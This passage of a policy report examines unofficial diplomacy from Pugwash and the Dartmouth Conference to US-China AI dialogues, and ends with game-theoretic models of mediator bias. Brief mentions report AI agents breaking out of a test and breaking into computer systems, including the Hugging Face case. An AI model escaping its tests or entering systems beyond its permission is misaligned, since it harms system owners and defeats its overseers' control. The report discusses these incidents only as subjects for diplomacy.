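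In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to study how such ideas reached Soviet leaders. According to Kraft and colleagues, he credits Pugwash with a role in preparing both the 1972 treaty and the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Physics Today's review of the book found his argument powerful, especially because officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Outsiders could have influence partly because Khrushchev had reason to welcome support from respected scientists elsewhere. His own military and most of his weapons scientists opposed the halt to nuclear testing that he announced in 1958.

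Sceptics reply that the leaders had their own reasons to limit arms. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to limit testing, and by 1972 both governments faced the enormous cost of missile defences that might not work. According to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's book, many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Others have described Western campaigners for arms control as unwitting tools of Soviet foreign policy.

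The archives cannot settle what the unofficial talks achieved. Evangelista told an interviewer during his research that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to the notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Kraft and colleagues add that many relevant documents remain classified and that informal conversations leave few traces. They write that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, but say only that it may have influenced policy directly. Evangelista evidently wrote an introduction to a review forum at ISSF, a network of security scholars, where he says that newer research gives a much fuller account than his book could, even of the Soviet side.

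The organisers' own claims need more caution. Pugwash (1964) wrote in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal at the United Nations to let each side keep a small number of nuclear weapons during disarmament. It cited a close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and those at the official talks in Geneva. But the same match would appear if Soviet officials had briefed their scientists on a proposal they were already preparing, or if everyone had read the same books on strategy.

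### The Dartmouth Conference

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, organised the first Dartmouth Conference at Dartmouth College in 1960. The Ford Foundation paid for early meetings, and the Kettering Foundation, a private research foundation, later became the main American sponsor. The Soviet hosts were organisations close to the state, at first the Soviet Peace Committee. The participants, who included writers, scholars, business people and former officials, discussed political relations more than weapons technology. They spoke off the record, so most of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from participants.

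Cousins is the best evidence that people from this circle reached national leaders. He travelled to see Khrushchev twice in 1962 and 1963 as Kennedy's emissary, to try to revive the stalled test ban negotiations. In *The Role of Norman Cousins and Track II Diplomacy*, Pietrobon (2016) uses new documents and secret White House recordings to argue that historians have overlooked his important contribution, though he grants that Cousins played only a small part. This is stronger evidence than a participant's memory of a useful discussion. However, Cousins was carrying messages for a president, so these trips belong to the history of back channels. The conference may have made him a more credible messenger by giving him Soviet contacts, but his authority came from Kennedy.

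Dartmouth's influence is harder to isolate because the same people met for decades, and some moved in and out of government or advised those in power. James Voorhees, the historian of the conference, distinguishes direct influence on state policy from influence on the opinions around it. A dialogue of this kind is more likely to influence opinions, but that influence is much harder to prove.

### The two academies

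The US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, founded its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. In 1981 the committee began meeting regularly with a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Private foundations paid much of the American cost, while the Soviet Academy was a state institution. According to its archivist, Boyd (2022), the separate American Academy of Arts and Sciences steered US participation in Pugwash from 1961 to 2005.

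The committee's American members included physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons or advised presidents. They could discuss the details of missile defences and nuclear test detection with Soviet scientists who had comparable experience. The two groups met in private and did not negotiate a common public position. Each group could report to its own government, so officials on both sides could learn what was discussed even when relations between the two countries were very poor.

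That route became especially valuable after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, because he listened to the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) call Velikhov the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race. They knew the work at first hand, but they are hardly neutral, since one of the four, Roald Sagdeev, was Velikhov's lifelong friend and another, Thomas Cochran, worked with him on the seismic stations. Their account supports the claim that Velikhov had influence with Gorbachev, but it does not show which of Velikhov's ideas came from the academy meetings and which he would have had anyway.

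### Seismic stations near the Soviet test site

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy to monitor the two countries' main nuclear test sites. Cochran led the project for the Council, which raised the money from private donors. That summer American seismologists set up recorders at three places around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. The agreement also provided for stations near the American test site in Nevada.

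Almost nothing about the arrangement was secret. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1985, and its leaders wanted to show that foreigners could verify a test ban. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and was not a party to the agreement. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it had the American seismologists switch off their recorders during its tests. They could still use earthquakes and other signals to study how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which helped them estimate how small an explosion they could detect.

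The stations disproved the belief that the Soviet Union would never let Americans put instruments near its test site. In 1988 the two governments went further, and each measured one explosion at the other's site. The order of events suggests that the private project made official cooperation easier, but Gorbachev was already opening the country to inspection for reasons of his own. Kraft and colleagues cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth's study of scientists' arms control work in the 1980s as one of the studies that found this kind of influence hard to assess.

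### Nuclear security talks between the United States and China

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, organises a dialogue on nuclear security with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center. The Center belongs to the Chinese state, so this is another "unofficial" dialogue that a government body co-hosts. It covers how to protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and attack, a less contentious subject than the size of either country's arsenal.

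The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*, published in September 2026, describes a meeting in Beijing that July. Participants met at a training centre that the United States and China had agreed to build together in 2011, when relations were better. They discussed how AI could make security exercises more realistic and improve the tracking of nuclear material. They also discussed how it could help attackers or lead staff to rely on it too much. They agreed that humans should stay involved in all decisions about AI in nuclear facilities, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency needs the money and authority to govern its use there.

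The article makes a plausible case that the dialogue has preserved technical contact while official relations worsened. Meeting several times since 2018 is itself an achievement. But the account comes from one of the organisers, and it lists points on which experts agreed without tracing any of them to a decision by either government.

### What the more influential talks had in common

The most influential talks gave officials something specific to consider. The sealed recorders addressed a known obstacle in the test ban negotiations, and a minister could ask his advisers whether the devices would work. The stations in Kazakhstan went further by testing a solution in the field. Governments could more easily ignore general appeals for peace or use them as propaganda, as Rabinowitch warned Eaton.

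Repeated meetings helped because participants could return to a problem and learn whose judgement to trust. Pugwash had been meeting for five years when the six scientists proposed the recorders. The American argument against missile defences took even longer to gain acceptance, and Kosygin was still rejecting it three years after scientists presented it at Pugwash. A host that judged its dialogue after one or two meetings would have concluded that both efforts had failed.

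Access to leaders probably mattered most. The early Pugwash conferences attracted few Americans with influence in Washington, and Khrushchev complained that the decision makers were not there. This changed once participants such as Wiesner joined the Kennedy administration, and Velikhov later played a similar role under Gorbachev. Kraft and colleagues conclude that Pugwash could serve governments only when their own scientists and advisers took part.

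None of this proves that adding well-connected experts to a dialogue will make it influential, because governments are more likely to send such people when they already want an agreement. Failed dialogues also tend to leave fewer archives and attract fewer historians, so the famous cases may make unofficial talks look more successful than they usually are.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

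Governments controlled nuclear weapons and employed or consulted many of the scientists who understood them, but much of the essential knowledge about frontier AI belongs to private companies. An independent professor may know a great deal about how models work in general but not know why one company's agent broke out of a test. The engineer who does know needs the employer's permission to explain it. Pugwash's practice of sending proceedings to all participants would also be dangerous for the developer, because some participants might work for competitors.

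Wiesner could take an idea to the president, who commanded the weapons, but an official who learns about a fault in an AI model usually has to persuade the company to correct it or find a law that requires it to. But a company can fix its own test procedures without a treaty, so a private discussion between engineers could lead to a useful change within days, even if no head of government heard of it.

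AI negotiators also have no agreed quantity to measure. In 1959, American and Soviet scientists clashed over the data, theories and instruments used to detect underground nuclear tests, according to an article in Physics Today. But they were arguing about the size of explosions and the number of unidentified tremors. Diplomats could translate that into a number of inspections and bargain over whether it should be three or seven. There is no comparable unit for how close a model came to causing a disaster, or for how much it would help an attacker. Governments do not even use the same definition of a serious incident, as the European and Californian reporting rules show.

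An underground explosion also sends waves through the earth that other countries can record without permission, but an AI failure inside a company may leave no trace outside it. Even the victim of an attack may not notice it. Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told them. Sealed recorders would not have helped, because officials would first have needed the company's agreement to put monitoring equipment inside its systems.

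## The unofficial dialogues on AI held since 2019

The best-documented unofficial dialogues on AI have brought together experts from China and the West. Retired officers discussed weapons in some of them, and staff from Western developers met Chinese scientists in others. The table compares five of these dialogues. It lists no funder where the accounts described below do not name one, although the organisers may have done so elsewhere.

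| Dialogue and host | Funder | Participants | Developers present | Published results | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security, since 2019; Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation | Security and technology experts, some of them retired officers | None among the 17 named Chinese members | Interim report and articles | Continues |
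| Geneva meetings, July and October 2023; Shaikh Group | Not named | Company staff and experts from Chinese state-backed institutions | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, but no major Chinese company | No joint statement reported | Unclear; organisers planned more talks in 2024 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since October 2023; Safe AI Forum | Not named | Leading computer scientists and governance experts | Several Chinese industry representatives in March 2024 | Joint statements | Apparently continues |
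| Military AI, meeting in Thailand in May 2024; host not named | Not named | Retired US officials and Chinese experts close to government | None mentioned | Draft standards, not reported as published | Unclear |
| Several dialogues of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Not named | Not listed | Not known | Not known | Meeting planned for the autumn |

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started their dialogue in October 2019. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, funded the meetings, which took place in neutral countries,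 as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* discloses. Neither funder is a government or a frontier developer. But Brookings has many other donors and Tsinghua is a state university, so others also have influence over the hosts.

The Tsinghua report lists 17 people on the Chinese team. Most are academics, and two are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. None of the 17 gives a company as an employer, but the list ends by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that serving officials or company staff took part.

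The two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. They also agreed that weapons using AI need human oversight and should comply with the laws of war. Each side could accept these principles without changing any particular weapon.

The glossary was the more laborious part of the work. Tsinghua proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and by February 2023 the experts had agreed on a joint interpretation of 25. A year later, in Munich, they discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set the two governments' published definitions side by side rather than seeking a compromise, so that readers could see where American and Chinese officials might use the same word for different things. The teams also planned a working group to simulate military uses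 of AI and develop crisis procedures.

The dialogue was still running in the summer of 2026. R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recorded Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) just after appearing with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua at a United Nations conference. He and his host, Ryan Hass, have taken part in the dialogue. Hass said he had heard scepticism about track two inside and outside government. Edelman replied that officials have no time to hold "100-hour dialogues" or write 50-page studies, and that they can disown whatever private experts suggest. He said track two should produce better ideas than official talks, though he did not claim it has better access.

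Hass described the dialogue's progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. He is a participant, but his judgement is less flattering than most participants' and fits the history of Pugwash. Edelman also reported that the Chinese side is worried about terrorists using AI to develop biological weapons. Frontier developers would know more about that kind of misuse than retired officers would.

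### Simulated accidents in Thailand

Another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the two governments' first official talks on AI. The meeting was part of a series that had taken up AI in about 2018. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, was on the American side. He and an unnamed former senior US official described the series to the news site DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The article names neither the host nor the funder, so it is hard to judge whose interests the meeting served.

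The Chinese participants at first wanted to agree on general principles. The Americans responded with an exercise involving two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". In it, one country's algorithm-controlled weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot, although nobody ordered the attack. The players soon saw that no government would believe this explanation in a tense period. A country could make it credible only if it had tested the weapon carefully beforehand and could show others how it worked.

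The group then compared definitions and drafted a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said they had talked past each other until both sides wrote down their terms. For example, the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform". The two sides also had real disagreements about acceptable risk when they discussed testing. A Chinese participant once suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough and said a failure would mean one dead American. The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

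In Thailand the American side hoped to finish standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its military equipment, so the group sought rules that would make each country's own investigation credible to the other. The investigating country would have to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. Of the dialogues' known results, this work comes closest to what governments need after a frontier AI incident. A developer whose agent has broken into a foreign computer system must also persuade a suspicious government that the break-in was an accident and that the fault has been fixed.

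Although unofficial, the group was close to government. The Americans met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans for Chinese intelligence, but was not worried, because an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster. That reasoning applies to ideas that both sides want to spread, but it would not reassure a company engineer who knew how to get past a model's safeguards.

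The group planned to turn next to generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. Shanahan told KPBS that by September 2026 he had noticed a change in the Chinese experts he met. They acknowledged that China was behind in some areas but considered AI too important not to discuss.

### Developers in Geneva

The meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023 are the clearest known case of a mediation group bringing frontier developers together with Chinese experts. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle East conflicts, hosted them. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent scientists and policy experts, who met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The meetings became public when the Financial Times reported on them in January 2024.

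A negotiator who attended told the newspaper that White House, British and Chinese officials had known about the meetings in advance. This protected the companies from the charge that they were conducting their own foreign policy, but their customers and legislators did not know about the talks.

The participants discussed misinformation, investment in safety research and ways to cooperate on technical questions. One of them argued that international standards on AI safety would be impossible without agreement "between this set of actors". But important members of that set did not attend, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Google DeepMind, though DeepMind received a briefing. The Chinese academics could explain how researchers in their country saw the risks, but they could not commit a Chinese company to a test or tell the Americans what had gone wrong in one.

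Participants said that policy proposals from the talks contributed to discussions around the UN Security Council's session on AI in July 2023 and the British AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Only the first meeting could have affected the July session, and the newspaper did not link any proposal to a particular decision. The negotiator also said that more talks were planned, on how to align AI with the laws and values of each society.

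The Financial Times named no funder. Salman Shaikh, the group's chief executive, said he wanted joint scientific work to lead eventually to global safety standards. The three developers declined to comment on their participation, so it is unclear from the newspaper's report whether they contributed money or helped choose the agenda. Either would matter a great deal if such a group later hosted talks about an incident involving one of them.

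### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four prominent computer scientists convened the first International Dialogues on AI Safety: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house in England, and the second in Beijing in March 2024.

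Unlike the hosts in Geneva, these organisers published statements of what the participants had agreed. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI, reports that both statements dealt with misinformation, the possible use of AI by terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. Several representatives of Chinese industry and leading policy experts attended the Beijing meeting. IAPS notes that some people from companies signed the Beijing statement, though IAPS knew of fewer warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from their American counterparts.

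Yao also signed a more detailed statement with Western academics in November 2023. It called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and instant shutdown procedures, the Financial Times reported. It also asked developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. A public statement lets politicians and journalists see what respected scientists from both countries can support. But everyone present knows the discussion may end in a text with their name on it, which discourages them from admitting to a failure.

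*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mentions the statements from Ditchley and Beijing and says that track-two initiatives have informed later official negotiations. Officials were already discussing misuse and loss of control by then, so the overlap in subjects is weak evidence that the statements influenced governments.

The dialogues more plausibly had an effect within China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. It argues that leading Chinese figures made safety a legitimate policy subject at home by attending events such as the Bletchley Park summit and signing a global statement about extinction risk, though safety still ranked below economic growth. Carnegie's argument is about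 international contact in general, so these dialogues deserve only part of the credit.

Concordia's account of the first two meetings names the scientists who convened them but doesn't say who funded the meetings. The series still mattered to Chinese experts in 2026. That September, Xiao cited it as a place where specialists were already discussing misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

### The National Committee and newer dialogues

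The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs several track-two dialogues. Sarah Beran, its incoming president, told KPBS in September 2026 that the next meeting was due within a couple of months. She hoped to use whatever Trump and Xi said about AI at their summit to start discussion of the subject. She said both sides would first need to feel that the meeting was a safe place to talk.

KPBS did not report who takes part or who pays. Beran's years as a diplomat give the committee an obvious link to the US government, but former officials are most useful to a host while their old colleagues are still in office, and she served on Biden's National Security Council. Some participants in track-two talks also said that the Trump administration was less engaged with the talks than its predecessors were.

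Officials take part in another series, the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue. Its third meeting, held in Beijing in August 2026, included Chinese government agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The agenda covered AI, political trust and trade.

Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Like Tsinghua's talks with Brookings, these concentrated on international security. The hosts published their findings in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

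### Concordia AI's count of 12

Concordia AI counts 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to a September 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel. He does not explain how Concordia arrived at the number.

For its 2024 report, Concordia built a database of track-two and track-one-and-a-half dialogues between China and Western countries, then picked out those that focused on AI and had met since 2022. Counting each series as one dialogue however often it met, Concordia found eight, only two of which were mainly about frontier safety. For comparison, it estimated that the United States and China alone had 40 or more unofficial dialogues across all subjects.

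The number of dialogues may well have grown from eight to 12, but the figures may not be comparable. Kimmel mentions only track two, whereas the earlier total also included talks with officials. It is also unclear whether the counts include series that have stopped meeting. The 12 may come from a separate Concordia survey of these dialogues, mentioned in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Any such count omits talks that are still secret, as the Geneva meetings were for months.

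### Concordia AI visits OpenAI

In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Politico reported the visit on 18 November. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

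Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said that American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would slow the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia is well placed to answer the question about companies, but its answer is second-hand, and Maxwell mentions nobody from a Chinese developer in the delegation.

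In *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) told an audience of researchers that Concordia describes itself as a "social enterprise". The term covers both organisations that sell services and those that rely on donations, so it does not show how Concordia is funded. Maxwell does not say who paid for the trip either. Concordia's working ties are clearer. It wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is itself a developer, and it tests Chinese companies' models for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 it reported that it had briefed Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum.

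These ties make Concordia a useful go-between, but they could also make both sides suspicious of it. An American official might wonder what a group based in Beijing can say about a Chinese company's failure, and a Chinese official might wonder what the group tells OpenAI. Maxwell quotes no critic of the visit, but the political climate was poor. The Trump administration was considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into such use.

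### Who is missing

Concordia found in 2024 that most participants in these dialogues were specialists in foreign policy or the military. Academic scientists, people from industry, and experts on biosecurity or cybersecurity were less common.

Chinese companies are the most conspicuous gap in these dialogues. Some of their representatives went to the Beijing meeting of March 2024, but the largest firms stayed away from Geneva, and relations have since worsened. In July 2026, Chinese technology firms refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The visit came as the United States was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. The firms might still accept an invitation from a private host, since this delegation worked for Congress,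 but their refusal suggests that a host would need to show them that attending would not help someone build a case against them.

Official talks would not automatically fill the gap. Edelman pointed out that when diplomats call a process "intergovernmental", they generally mean it excludes companies and civil society. He considers this a poor fit for AI, which private companies developed with much help from universities. Xiao calls the distance between those who understand AI and those who govern it an "expertise-authority gap".

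The published lists of participants also omit victims of incidents and most countries outside China and the West, although an AI agent can enter a computer system anywhere. Australia was not a party to the US-China dialogues, and the Medicare breach would have been of little diplomatic interest to either side.

### Objections to talking

Kimmel summarises the case of some American critics who see little point in talking to China about AI safety. They argue that China has reason to concede very little and can use long negotiations to delay measures it dislikes while looking responsible. Its record of enforcing earlier agreements on trade and hacking gives them no reason to expect better. They also object that the two sides may use the same words with different aims. When Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, for instance, he may be thinking of protection against foreign technology as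 well as accidents.

The objection about terminology has some merit. According to Concordia, a single Chinese term covers both AI "safety", which concerns the harm a system may cause, and AI "security", which concerns attacks on the system itself. Brookings and Tsinghua have been compiling a glossary to address this problem. The other criticisms apply more to negotiated agreements than to unofficial talks, which cannot bind anyone. Unofficial talks could still do harm if a government delayed a necessary rule because experts were making progress in them.

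Kimmel also asked veterans of official US-China dialogues and participants in unofficial talks on AI safety to rate 12 topics for their value and for the chances of progress between the two governments. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the veterans saw a better than even chance of productive talks on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

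People who have spent years in a dialogue have reason to believe in it, but they may also have seen signs of agreement that the diplomats have not. The poll measured expectations, so it cannot show which group is right. A host that asks only its own participants whether a topic is ready for official talks will probably get an optimistic answer.

### Risk in general, incidents hardly at all

None of these dialogues is publicly known to have examined a real frontier AI incident or case of misuse. The group that met in Thailand used invented military accidents, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams planned their own scenarios. An article in China-US Focus describes such simulations as an especially valuable part of past expert exchanges. They let people practise a response without accusing anyone, but because the algorithms are invented, no owner has to decide whether to hand over records.

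Timing explains part of this. When the developers went to Geneva in 2023, AI agents that could break into computer networks on their own were still a future worry. Three years later there were real cases to discuss. Yet Maxwell lists Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible slowdown as the subjects of Concordia's American visit, and does not mention the Hugging Face break-in three months before the visit. Confidential talks may have covered it.

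Organisers also tend to choose subjects on which agreement looks possible. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find common ground, and sets aside topics that would be too sensitive. This approach is sensible for a new dialogue, but it tends to rule out recent incidents, which are almost always sensitive because somebody is to blame and lawyers may already be involved. Members of a dialogue that follows it for years will get better at discussing hypothetical risks but learn little about real failures.

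Chinese experts have shown interest in going further. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that the two countries exchange information on safety incidents and on how they test models, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She insisted that the exchange be mutual and that China would not simply submit to reporting rules written in the United States. Her proposal, published around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, reflected her own views and was not an offer from the Chinese government.

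In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case. She takes this as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. The case is weaker evidence than she suggests, since anyone can use an open model without talking to the company that made it. But it would make a good subject for a closed meeting, because a Chinese product was part of the defence and the Chinese participants would not be there only to hear Americans admit a failure.

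Xiao thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than technology. Researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet, and some fear that they could lose a visa or cause trouble for their employers by having a good-faith technical discussion. She recommends meeting online or in third countries, and setting up contact points in both governments for AI emergencies. Meeting in a third country can solve the visa problem, but engineers would still need their employers' permission to speak.

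## How a sponsor's ties affect a channel: models and statistics

A frontier developer may offer to pay for private talks about AI incidents, including its own. Political scientists have studied a related problem, "mediator bias", which is a third party's preference for an outcome that favours one side. Using evidence from wars and international crises, they have argued for decades about whether a good mediator must be neutral, as many people assume, and some have concluded that a biased mediator can do better than a neutral one. Because this research is about mediators, it applies to a sponsor only as far as the sponsor influences the host.

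### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, Russian envoys gave the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, a similar warning about a ground invasion, and he accepted NATO's terms.

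Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to what each mediator wanted. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have told Galtieri that the British would fight whether or not Haig himself believed it. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had no reason to talk Milosevic into an unnecessary concession. Kydd acknowledges a rival account of the Serbian case, in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little.

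Kydd also claims, more surprisingly, that a neutral mediator has the same problem as Haig. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, because frightened parties make larger concessions. Both sides know this, so they ignore the warning. A party will believe that its opponent is ready to fight only if it hears this from someone who would gladly have reported that the opponent would back down.

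### A worked example

This example simplifies Kydd's model and uses invented numbers. Two parties, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, and A can offer B either 0.5 or 0.3. B may be strong or weak. A cannot tell which, but puts the chance that B is strong at 0.4. Both types accept 0.5. A weak B also accepts 0.3, but a strong B rejects it and fights, which leaves A with 0.4.

Without advice, A keeps 0.5 for certain by making the high offer. The low offer leaves A with 0.7 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong, so A expects (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.58. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% risk of conflict.

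Now suppose a mediator has information about B that is right 90% of the time. It indicates a strong B in 42% of cases: 36% in which B is strong (0.4 × 0.9) and 6% in which B is weak (0.6 × 0.1). When it indicates a strong B, the chance that B is strong is therefore 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 86%. It indicates a weak B in the other 58% of cases, and the chance that B is strong is then 0.04 ÷ 0.58, or about 7%.

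| What A knows | Chance that B is strong | A expects from offering 0.3 | A expects from offering 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting odds | 40% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| The mediator's information indicates "strong" | 86% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| The mediator's information indicates "weak" | 7% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

If A trusted the mediator, A would offer 0.5 after hearing "strong" and 0.3 after hearing "weak". Saying "strong" would then remove all risk of conflict, while saying "weak" would leave a 7% risk even when the mediator's information points to "weak". A mediator who cares only about peace therefore always says "strong". A expects this, learns nothing from the message, and returns to the low offer, with its 40% risk of conflict.

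Suppose instead that the mediator puts weight *w* on what A ends up with and weight *k* on avoiding conflict. After information that B is weak, the choice is as follows:

- telling the truth is worth 0.679*w* − 0.069*k*, because A makes the low offer and runs a small risk of conflict;
- lying is worth 0.5*w*, because A makes the high offer and B accepts it.

Telling the truth is better if 0.179*w* exceeds 0.069*k*, which means *w* must be more than about 0.385*k*. If the mediator's information is that B is strong, telling the truth is worth 0.5*w* and lying only 0.443*w* − 0.857*k*, so this mediator is honest then too. A can therefore believe the advice in both cases. Conflict now occurs only when the mediator mistakes a strong B for a weak one, and the risk falls to 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%.

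A's expected result rises only a little, from 0.58 to about 0.60. B also gains, because a strong B now usually gets 0.5 without a fight and a weak B occasionally gets 0.5 by mistake. B may therefore have good reason to accept this mediator, even though the mediator favours A.

In Kydd's full model, a mediator who is too loyal to A can give it bad advice. The mediator does not bear A's costs of fighting, so a very partisan one may urge A to stand firm when A would rather concede. In the example, A's payoff of 0.4 from conflict could be expected winnings of 0.6 minus costs of 0.2. A mediator who ignored those costs would then hide the news that B is strong if *w* exceeded 7.5*k*.

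### The case for neutral mediators

Robert Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) uses a similar model but argues that impartial mediators will generally do better than biased ones. However, Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if its preferred outcome lies between the two settlements on offer, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care which settlement the parties choose.

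In the worked example, A keeps either 0.5 or 0.7 if there is no conflict. A mediator who would most like A to keep 0.65 is impartial by Rauchhaus's definition. But because 0.65 is closer to 0.7 than to 0.5, the mediator has some reason to tell A when a small offer is safe, and Kydd would say that the mediator leans towards A. Kydd and Rauchhaus agree that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war will not be believed.

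Kydd himself made a case for even-handed mediators when the problem is mistrust. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), a working paper for an article he published the next year, considers two parties who would both gain from cooperating but fear that the other will cheat. A developer and a regulator may be in this position. The developer could give a full account of an incident if the regulator promised not to use it as evidence, but each may suspect the other of planning to benefit without keeping its side of the deal.

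In the model, each side gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. A side that cooperates alone loses *a*, while one that cheats a cooperative partner gets *b*. A side that believes its partner will cooperate with probability *q* will itself cooperate only if *b* is no greater than 1 − *a*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *a* and *q* are both 0.5, *b* must be 0.5 or less. A believable assurance that raises *q* to 0.9 raises that limit to about 0.94. Mediators can therefore make cooperation much more likely by vouching for an honest party.

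A mediator who only wants the parties to cooperate will vouch for everyone, including cheats, so nobody will believe its assurances. A biased mediator will vouch for its favourite. Kydd finds that, in a single round of talks, a mediator can be honest with both sides only if it would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploit the other. He calls such a mediator "exploitation averse". George Mitchell, the American senator who mediated in Northern Ireland, told the parties that his only interest was to help them and the people there. Kydd points out that this, taken literally, would have made him useless for building trust.

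A somewhat biased mediator can still be credible when talks are repeated. If the parties dismiss a mediator who vouches for someone who then cheats, the mediator may put its reputation ahead of helping the side it favours. Kydd's example is the private judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of dishonest merchants and needed to be trusted at the next fair. Concern for reputation is not enough if the bias is too strong or if the mediator has too much to gain from a single success. Bill Clinton had too much to gain at Camp David in 2000, because an Israeli-Palestinian settlement would have brought him enormous credit and he could not expect another chance like it.

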